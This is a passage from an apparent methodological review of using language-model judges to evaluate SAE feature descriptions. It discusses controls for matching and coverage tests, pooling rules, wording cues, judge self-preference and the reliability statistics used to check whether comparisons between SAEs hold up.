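The study also does not show that the cues put features in the wrong order. It tested this with token-by-token simulation on 49 features, using new excerpts cut at random positions so that the peak could fall anywhere. The average score of one judge, a commercial model called Jev, fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's excerpts to 0.331 on the new ones, but the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. The new excerpts were also longer and included more inactive text, so losing the position cue may not explain the whole drop. Scores from differently prepared tests are not comparable, but one test may still rank features correctly.

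### Shuffled descriptions

The judges also did well on the new excerpts, where both clearly used the descriptions. With the correct descriptions, Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations. When each feature got another feature's description, the correlation fell to 0.013. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available judge, it fell from 0.194 to 0.019.

Shuffling the descriptions tests whether the judge uses them, but a baseline without descriptions is needed to test whether the task requires them. In another experiment in the study, a small model learned to predict activations from Neuronpedia's excerpts and descriptions, and scored 0.526 on features it had not seen. It kept only 31% of this score when the descriptions were shuffled, but the same model trained without any descriptions reached 0.438, or 83% of the full score. A large drop after shuffling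 therefore doesn't show that the task requires descriptions, because a wrong description can mislead a model that would have done well with none.

The study recommends reporting each score alongside the best score a rule can achieve without using the description. The same applies to tests of whole lists, but discrimination and coverage need different controls.

### Controls for discrimination

The simplest control for the ten-way matching test is to give the judge a list from an eleventh text that is not among the candidates. In 10% of trials, the judge should then pick the text designated as correct. A higher rate would mean that something other than the list, such as the text's length or its position in the prompt, makes it stand out.

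Random distractors make this unlikely. If all ten texts come from the same collection and the researcher picks the right answer from them at random, no rule that ignores the list can be right more than 10% of the time on average. Harder distractors can remove this protection. Suppose a researcher takes a text and adds the nine most similar ones. If texts were points on a line, the original would usually lie somewhere in the middle. A judge could often find it by picking the text that most resembles the others, much as the fuzzing rule picks the ninth token.

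One remedy is to choose ten similar texts and then make each one the right answer once. A rule that ignores the descriptions will pick the same text all ten times and be right exactly once, so the judge can do better only by using them.

These controls show whether the judge needs the list, but not whether a list made without the SAE would work as well. To test that, a researcher could replace the descriptions with the rarest words in the text. The judge would probably match such a list to its text almost every time, even though the list uses no activations, so a high discrimination score does not by itself show that a method has revealed anything about the model.

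### Controls for coverage

In the pairwise coverage test, the judge chose the turn-averaged list over the max-pooled per-token list on 79.7% of turns. A bias toward abstract phrases could produce this result on its own. To check for this bias, a researcher could keep both lists and replace the summary with one from another turn. If the verdicts almost never change, the judge is not comparing the lists with the summary.

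The opposite change is more informative. The judge gets the correct summary, but both lists, one from each SAE, come from the same unrelated turn. Neither list was written for the summarized text, so the judge is mostly comparing the general character of the two methods. The results below are hypothetical except for the published 79.7%.

| Win rate with the right lists | Win rate with lists from another turn | Likely explanation |
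|---|---|---|
| 79.7% | 50% | The preference depends on what the lists say about this turn |
| 79.7% | 65% | Part of the preference would exist for any turn |
| 79.7% | 80% | The judge would prefer the turn-averaged SAE whatever the text |

An unbiased judge could still produce a win rate above 50% with the wrong lists, because some descriptions are true of many turns. A list full of phrases like "Generic essay-style responses on broad topics" covers part of an unrelated summary. To test whether the judge favors the style itself, researchers would have to remove the descriptions that happen to be true and repeat the comparison. If the judge still chose the turn-averaged lists more often, it would be responding to style.

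A third control compares a method with itself. The judge sees the summary and two lists from the same SAE, one for the summarized turn and one for a different turn. The lists have the same style, so the judge can choose the right one more than half the time only by using their content. However, this is a matching test with two lists instead of two texts, and a single distinctive description could be enough to pass it, so it cannot replace the coverage test.

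## Pipeline choices that favour one method

A judge can pass all of these controls and still lead researchers to credit the wrong cause. It compares two lists of phrases, and their contents depend on the explainer's prompt, the pooling rule and the model that writes the phrases, as well as on the SAE. Der and colleagues report that the turn-averaged list beats the max-pooled per-token list on 79.7% of turns. Crediting turn averaging for this result requires three assumptions that are open to doubt: that only the SAE differed, that the judge did not react to wording that reveals where a list came from, and that it was not biased towards either list's style of phrasing.

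### What else differed between the lists

The explainer's input differed between SAEs. For each turn-averaged feature, it received whole turns, each with one number for the feature's strength. For per-token and nested features, it received turns in which the most active tokens had their own numbers.

| SAE | Trained to reconstruct | Explainer read | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | Turn means | Whole turns with one number each | None |
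| Per-token | Single tokens | Turns with numbers on the most active tokens | Sum or maximum |
| Nested | Both | Turns with numbers on the most active tokens | Sum or maximum |

The turn-averaged SAE differs from both of the others in every column. In the coverage test, the only comparisons that keep the explainer's prompt and the pooling rule the same are between the per-token SAE and the nested SAE, which has turn-level training. The per-token SAE does better under both pooling rules. This doesn't refute the case for averaging, because only half of the nested SAE's capacity is for turn-level features. The prompt may also have hurt the nested SAE, because nearly all the features in its lists are turn-level, but the prompt presented them as if they concerned single tokens. Describing these features again from whole turns would show how much the prompt matters.

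There was a good reason to use two prompts, because a turn-averaged feature has one strength for the whole turn and so has no token strengths to show. Running the turn-averaged SAE on single tokens would not supply usable ones, since its squared error there is 1.8 times the squared size of the activations, while replacing every activation with zero would give a ratio of 1.

Whole turns are therefore the only format that suits all three SAEs. To show a per-token feature in this format, a researcher would pool the feature's strengths over each turn and give the explainer the 25 highest-scoring turns. This might put the per-token SAE at a disadvantage, because the explainer would have to notice without help that 25 long turns all contain the word "design". The best control is to describe the per-token features once with each prompt and report both win rates. If the 79.7% win rate hardly changes,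 the difference in prompts had little effect on the result.

The turn-averaged SAE was also trained for three passes over its data, and the per-token SAE for only one. Each SAE came from a single run with one random starting point, and Delisle and Tan show that the starting point can strongly affect which features an SAE learns. They trained SAEs repeatedly on the same data and counted a feature as shared if another run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the five worst-affected models, which include Qwen-2.5-7B, runs shared 47–63% of all features but only 5–11% of the 50 most important ones. With BatchTopK, the type of SAE that Der and colleagues used, runs shared 33% of Qwen's 50 most important features.

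Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing them damages the model's predictions and used smaller dictionaries trained on encyclopedia articles, so their figures may not apply to the strongest features in a chatbot's turn. Training three SAEs of each type and comparing every turn-averaged SAE with every per-token SAE would give nine win rates. Their spread would show how much the 79.7% win rate depends on the particular training runs.

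### Pooling alone can decide a comparison

In the pairwise coverage test by Der and colleagues, the nested SAE's average win rate was 31.5% with sum pooling and 3.4% with max pooling. The two cases use the same SAE and feature descriptions and differ only in which features are selected.

Part of this gap arises because the two nested lists also compete against each other. The published averages imply that pooling by sum instead of maximum improves the nested SAE's average win rate against the other three configurations by only 4 to 13 points. But in the direct comparison, the sum-pooled list beats the max-pooled one at least 86.4% of the time. A reader who didn't know that both lists came from the same SAE would think this a more decisive win than the 79.7% for turn averaging.

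Pooling also affects scores in the embedding test. At k = 3, pooling by sum instead of maximum raises the per-token SAE's score by 0.030. The turn-averaged SAE scores only 0.016 higher than the sum-pooled per-token SAE, so the pooling rule has almost twice the effect of the choice of SAE.

No single pooling rule is clearly right for the per-token SAE. Der and colleagues read the lists and judged max-pooling much less reliable at capturing high-level characteristics, so they used sums in their worked examples. The five-way and embedding tests support their judgement, but in the pairwise test the judge gave the max-pooled list the higher average win rate.

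Other selection rules might have suited the per-token SAE better. One such rule would divide each feature's total by its usual total over other turns, which would favour features that are unusually strong in this one. In their experiment on personas, Der and colleagues removed features with a density above 20% on held-out data, because these are generic and active almost everywhere. They mention no such filter for the coverage lists. To make the comparison fair, researchers could try the same number of selection rules for every SAE, choose the best rule for each on one set of turns, and compare the SAEs on another set using those rules.

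### Wording that reveals the source

In the persona experiment, Der and colleagues print 80 descriptions from each of the two SAEs. "Token" or "tokens" appears in 43 of the per-token descriptions and in none of the turn-averaged ones. Twenty of the turn-averaged descriptions begin with a verb for what the assistant is doing, such as "explaining" or "providing", compared with one of the per-token descriptions.

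At that rate, ten descriptions would almost always be enough to recognise a per-token list, since the chance that none of them mentions tokens is less than 0.1%. The word is less common in the worked examples, where only 2 of the 18 per-token descriptions contain it, but a list of 50 would still include it five or six times. Two of the nested SAE's descriptions in these examples also mention tokens. This suggests that the prompt is part of the cause, because it showed the explainer numbers on individual tokens for both SAEs.

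Randomising the order of the lists does not hide these clues. A judge could infer from them that one list describes tokens and the other whole responses, and prefer the second when asked about a whole response. It might also choose that list without inferring anything about its source. Two of the printed descriptions are "Tokens within rhyming poetry lines across diverse topics" and "Assistant generating creative poems, verses, and rhyming content". For a turn that contains a poem, both convey roughly the same fact, but the second sounds much more like a description of the turn.

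Experiments on ordinary answers show that judges respond to clues of this kind. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven language models rate answers to 4,500 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, then changed something irrelevant to the answer's quality. In one condition, they put "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of the unchanged answer. In another, they added a note that 92% of reviewers had found it helpful. The judges' reactions varied with the type of clue and the subject, and they penalised answers heavily for negative clues.

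Xu and colleagues also examined the activations of three openly available judges. For each type of clue, they found a direction in the activations along which biased inputs differ from neutral ones. Adding this direction while the judge read an unaltered answer reproduced the biased scores, and subtracting it while the judge read an altered answer restored the original scores. Random directions of the same size had about a tenth of the effect, so the bias is systematic.

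The word "tokens" in feature descriptions plausibly affects the coverage verdicts, but nobody has measured this. Rewriting every description in a neutral style would test it. A language model other than the judge would receive the descriptions in random order, without their sources, and rewrite each as a short noun phrase without the words "tokens", "assistant" or "response". "Tokens within rhyming poetry lines" might become "rhyming poetry", and "The word 'design' and its inflected forms" could stay as it is.

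Two checks would show whether the rewriting has worked. The judge should do no better than chance (50%) at identifying which SAE a reworded description came from, unless the content reveals it. In a detection test, the new descriptions should also predict where their features are active as well as the old ones did. If the rewriting passes both checks and the turn-averaged list's win rate falls from 79.7% to, say, 65%, wording produced much of its lead.

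### Length and other properties a judge may reward

Many studies have found that judges favour longer answers, and Xu and colleagues include length among the clues they tested. The pairwise coverage test uses lists with equal numbers of descriptions, but the descriptions in one list could still be longer. In the printed examples for poetic writing and the evil persona, the 20 turn-averaged descriptions average 8.1 words and the 20 per-token descriptions average 8.0, so length is unlikely to explain the test's result.

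A preference for abstract phrases is harder to rule out, because the turn-averaged descriptions are more abstract and most fields in the summary are for abstract properties. None of these experiments measured whether judges prefer abstract text for its own sake.

The method from Arnaudo and colleagues could help show what the judge rewards. It models which properties the judge mentions and which item the judge names as stronger on each, and it corrects for position. Once the judge has mentioned a property, it names the first item as stronger with probability σ(Δ + β), where Δ is the difference between the items' scores on that property and β is the judge's preference for whichever item comes first. The researchers tested the method on 200 artificial cover letters in which they planted 16 relevant properties, such as years of experience, and report that it recovered all of them. They also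 propose using the judge's reasons to work out which properties count towards its overall decisions.

In a coverage test, the judge might mention that one list covers tone, uses more general terms or keeps referring to tokens. Researchers could then estimate how much each property affects the judge's choice. This method can find only properties that the judge mentions, and a judge may favour lists that avoid the word "tokens" without mentioning it.

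It also needs properties that vary separately. Arnaudo and colleagues made the planted properties nearly uncorrelated with each other and limited their correlation with the letter's length. In the coverage test, abstract phrases, descriptions without "tokens" and turn-averaged features nearly always occur together, so no statistical model of those verdicts can show which one caused the win. Neutral rewriting would help to separate them.

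### Claude as author and judge

Claude models wrote the descriptions, designed the summary, filled it in and acted as the judge. The judge may therefore show self-preference, a tendency to favour text written by itself or a related model. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that documents this bias, but they do not measure it in their own experiments.

Simple self-preference cannot explain why the turn-averaged SAE wins, because Claude wrote the descriptions in all five lists. It would become a problem if researchers compared a list that Claude had described with one that GPT had described. Even there, the one relevant result on feature descriptions is reassuring. Van der Ben and colleagues had Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini describe the same features and used Gemini Flash to score both sets. For Pythia-160M, a small language model, the averages were nearly equal:

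| Score | Descriptions by Gemini Flash | Descriptions by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.740 | 0.753 |
| Detection | 0.643 | 0.637 |
| Fuzzing | 0.555 | 0.550 |
| Purity | 0.621 | 0.615 |

The judge gave no clear advantage to its own descriptions. This is only indirect evidence about self-preference, since one explainer may have written better descriptions. These tasks also have right answers, so the judge's preferences have less room to affect the result than when it is asked which list is more complete.

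Claude wrote both the summaries and the feature descriptions, which can favour the turn-averaged SAE in another way. To write the summary, Claude read a whole turn and described it in short phrases. To describe a turn-averaged feature, it read 25 whole turns and described what they had in common. These tasks are nearly the same, so the summary and the description may use similar words. In the summary of the apples-and-oranges paragraph, the persona is a "Generic informational assistant offering basic comparative facts", and one turn-averaged feature is described as "Balanced, informative responses on general knowledge topics". A per-token description of a similar feature is more likely to mention prose tokens. The turn-averaged list could therefore match the summary better than the per-token list, even if the features behind both were equally informative.

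Der and colleagues acknowledge much of this in their limitations section. They write that the evaluation depends on the quality of language models at every stage, and that the explainer did not describe the turn-averaged and per-token features under identical conditions. They add that the embedding test still relies on descriptions from a language model, and leave a benchmark that needs no such model to future work.

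The embedding test does not use the judge, so prefill, list order and the judge's own preferences cannot affect its result. It keeps the unequal prompts, the pooling rules, the wording and the summaries, so a shared vocabulary could raise the turn-averaged SAE's score there too. The test's agreement with the judge is good evidence that the judge's preferences alone did not produce the SAE's win, but much weaker evidence that the SAE itself did.

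Using a judge from another developer would test the effect of the judge's preferences again, but the descriptions and the summary would still share a vocabulary. A better control would try Claude and one other model in each of the three roles (explainer, summariser and judge), giving eight combinations. If the turn-averaged SAE wins by a similar margin in all of them, shared authorship is not the reason. If it wins clearly only when the same model writes the descriptions and the summary, the shared vocabulary probably contributed.

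Self-preference needs a separate test, in which each judge compares two descriptions of the same features, one by each explainer. If Claude chose its own descriptions 60% of the time and the other judge chose them 45%, the 15-point difference would have to come from the judges, because both compared the same descriptions. Self-preference would be a likely cause.

### How pipeline choices affect single-feature scores

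For scores of single descriptions, van der Ben and colleagues measured the effects of several pipeline choices directly. They studied SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a larger multilingual model. They used four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and a version of purity from the *FADE* framework. In each experiment they aimed for about 250 features and changed one part of the pipeline:

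- **Corpus:** general web text from two collections (the Pile and C4), Wikipedia, or computer code.
- **Draw:** five random selections of ten examples from the 100 that most activate the feature.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- **Paraphrase:** the original description or one of three rewordings with the same meaning.

Gemini Flash was always the judge. In a separate experiment, they kept the rest of the pipeline fixed and compared three SAE designs.

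Their main measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares the differences between features with the variation in each feature's own scores:

ICC = σ²(between features) / (σ²(between features) + σ²(within features))

The ICC is 1 if every feature keeps its score when the pipeline changes, and about 0 if a feature's repeated scores are no more alike than the scores of different features. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good. In this invented example, three features get scores from a first draw of examples and then from one of two possible second draws.

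| Feature | First draw | Second draw, order kept | Second draw, order changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ICC with the first draw | | 0.95 | −0.36 |

The average falls from 0.6 to 0.5 in both cases, but only the first preserves the order of the features. The estimated ICC can be negative, as in the last column, when scores for the same feature vary more than we would expect from the differences between feature averages.

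The measured values follow, with Pythia first and Apertus second in each cell.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

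A feature's simulation or purity score from one draw barely predicts the same score from another. The score can change a lot even when the description hardly does. For one feature, the five draws produced nearly identical descriptions, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Checking that two explainers or two draws give similar descriptions is therefore no substitute for repeating the scoring.

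Some of the low reliability values across corpora may be legitimate, because a feature for code should score differently on Wikipedia. But reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text.

The last row reports the closest existing test of whether wording affects the scores of feature descriptions. Rewording barely changes simulation and detection scores, but it changes fuzzing scores a lot. Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases, which may make the scores look more stable than if another model had written them. Wording could matter more in the coverage test, because the judge compares phrases with other phrases, not with activations.

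### Pipeline variance and SAE variance

Van der Ben and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation comes from each source. They modelled each score as an overall average plus a random effect for each source, and divided the variance of each effect by the total variance. The table gives the percentages for Pythia and Apertus.

| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | SAE design |
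|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The four pipeline choices together account for at least 85% of the variance in every row, and the SAE design for at most 15%. The paper's main text gives somewhat different percentages, but they support the same conclusion. The differences between designs were also inconsistent. On Pythia, the largest gap between two designs was 0.44 standard deviations, on simulation, but the same two designs differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

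This is a serious problem when comparing scores from different papers, which van der Ben and colleagues warn against. It is less serious within a study that scores every SAE on the same corpus, because a corpus that raises all the scores equally does not favour any of them. Der and colleagues used the same turns and summaries for all five configurations, so these choices matter only if they suit one method better. The choices that differed between methods, such as the explainer's prompt and the pooling rule, are the greater concern.

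Average scores can also be stable when scores for single features are not. On Pythia, the ICC for detection across five draws was 0.18, but the average detection score stayed between 0.611 and 0.629. The low ICC is a problem for someone choosing ten features to study, but a difference of 0.1 between the averages of two SAEs is still reliable.

Simulation's average, by contrast, ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 over the five draws. With over 200 features, independent random variation in each feature's score should move the average by only a few hundredths. Something that affected a whole draw must also have changed, but the paper does not identify it. The prompt may add to the noise. The paper describes simulation as predicting the strength at each token, but the printed prompt specifies only one number per text, and a correlation over a few texts is much less stable than one over hundreds of tokens.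 The share of variance due to the draw may therefore be lower in other implementations.

Van der Ben and colleagues do not claim that their result holds for every judge, layer or SAE design. They used one judge, one layer per model, and between 100 and 267 features per condition. All three designs were per-token SAEs, which probably differ less from each other than from a turn-averaged SAE. No one has done the same analysis for whole lists, so we don't know how much the pipeline and the SAE each affect the coverage test.

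### Repeating and reporting the pipeline

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check to run before interpreting a difference between SAEs. Researchers repeat the whole evaluation several times while varying one choice, preferably the draw of examples, because this is cheap and often causes the most instability. They then calculate the ICC, which should be at least 0.5, and check whether the same features come out on top. For the top k features from two runs, A and B, the overlap is

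J = (number of features in both) / (number of features in either)

Chance alone would give a J of about k/(2N − k) for N features. The lift is the observed J divided by this value, and it should be at least 2.

The second threshold is easy to pass. With 250 features and k = 10, the chance value is 10/490, or 0.020. If the two top-ten lists share only one feature, J is 1/19, or 0.053, and the lift is 2.6. A researcher selecting individual features should therefore look at the overlap itself. Van der Ben and colleagues describe passing both thresholds as only a minimum condition for a reliable comparison.

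The equivalent for the coverage test would be to draw new examples for each feature, have the explainer describe the features again, and repeat the pairwise comparisons. Five draws would give five win rates for the turn-averaged SAE against the max-pooled per-token SAE. A range of 76% to 83% would mean the choice of examples hardly matters, while a range of 50% to 90% would mean the published 79.7% depended heavily on which examples were drawn. Using 200 turns instead of 2,000 would reduce the computation, because the explainer would only have to describe the features listed for those turns.

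The accompanying reporting checklist covers the corpus, the number of examples and how researchers selected them, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. Der and colleagues report the corpus and the 25 examples per feature, but they name the explainer as Claude without giving a version and describe no repeated draws. For comparisons of whole lists, the checklist adds the explainer's prompt for each method, the pooling rule, the length of the lists, and the models that wrote the summaries and acted as the judge. For single features, it omits the judge, probably because van der Ben and colleagues never varied it.
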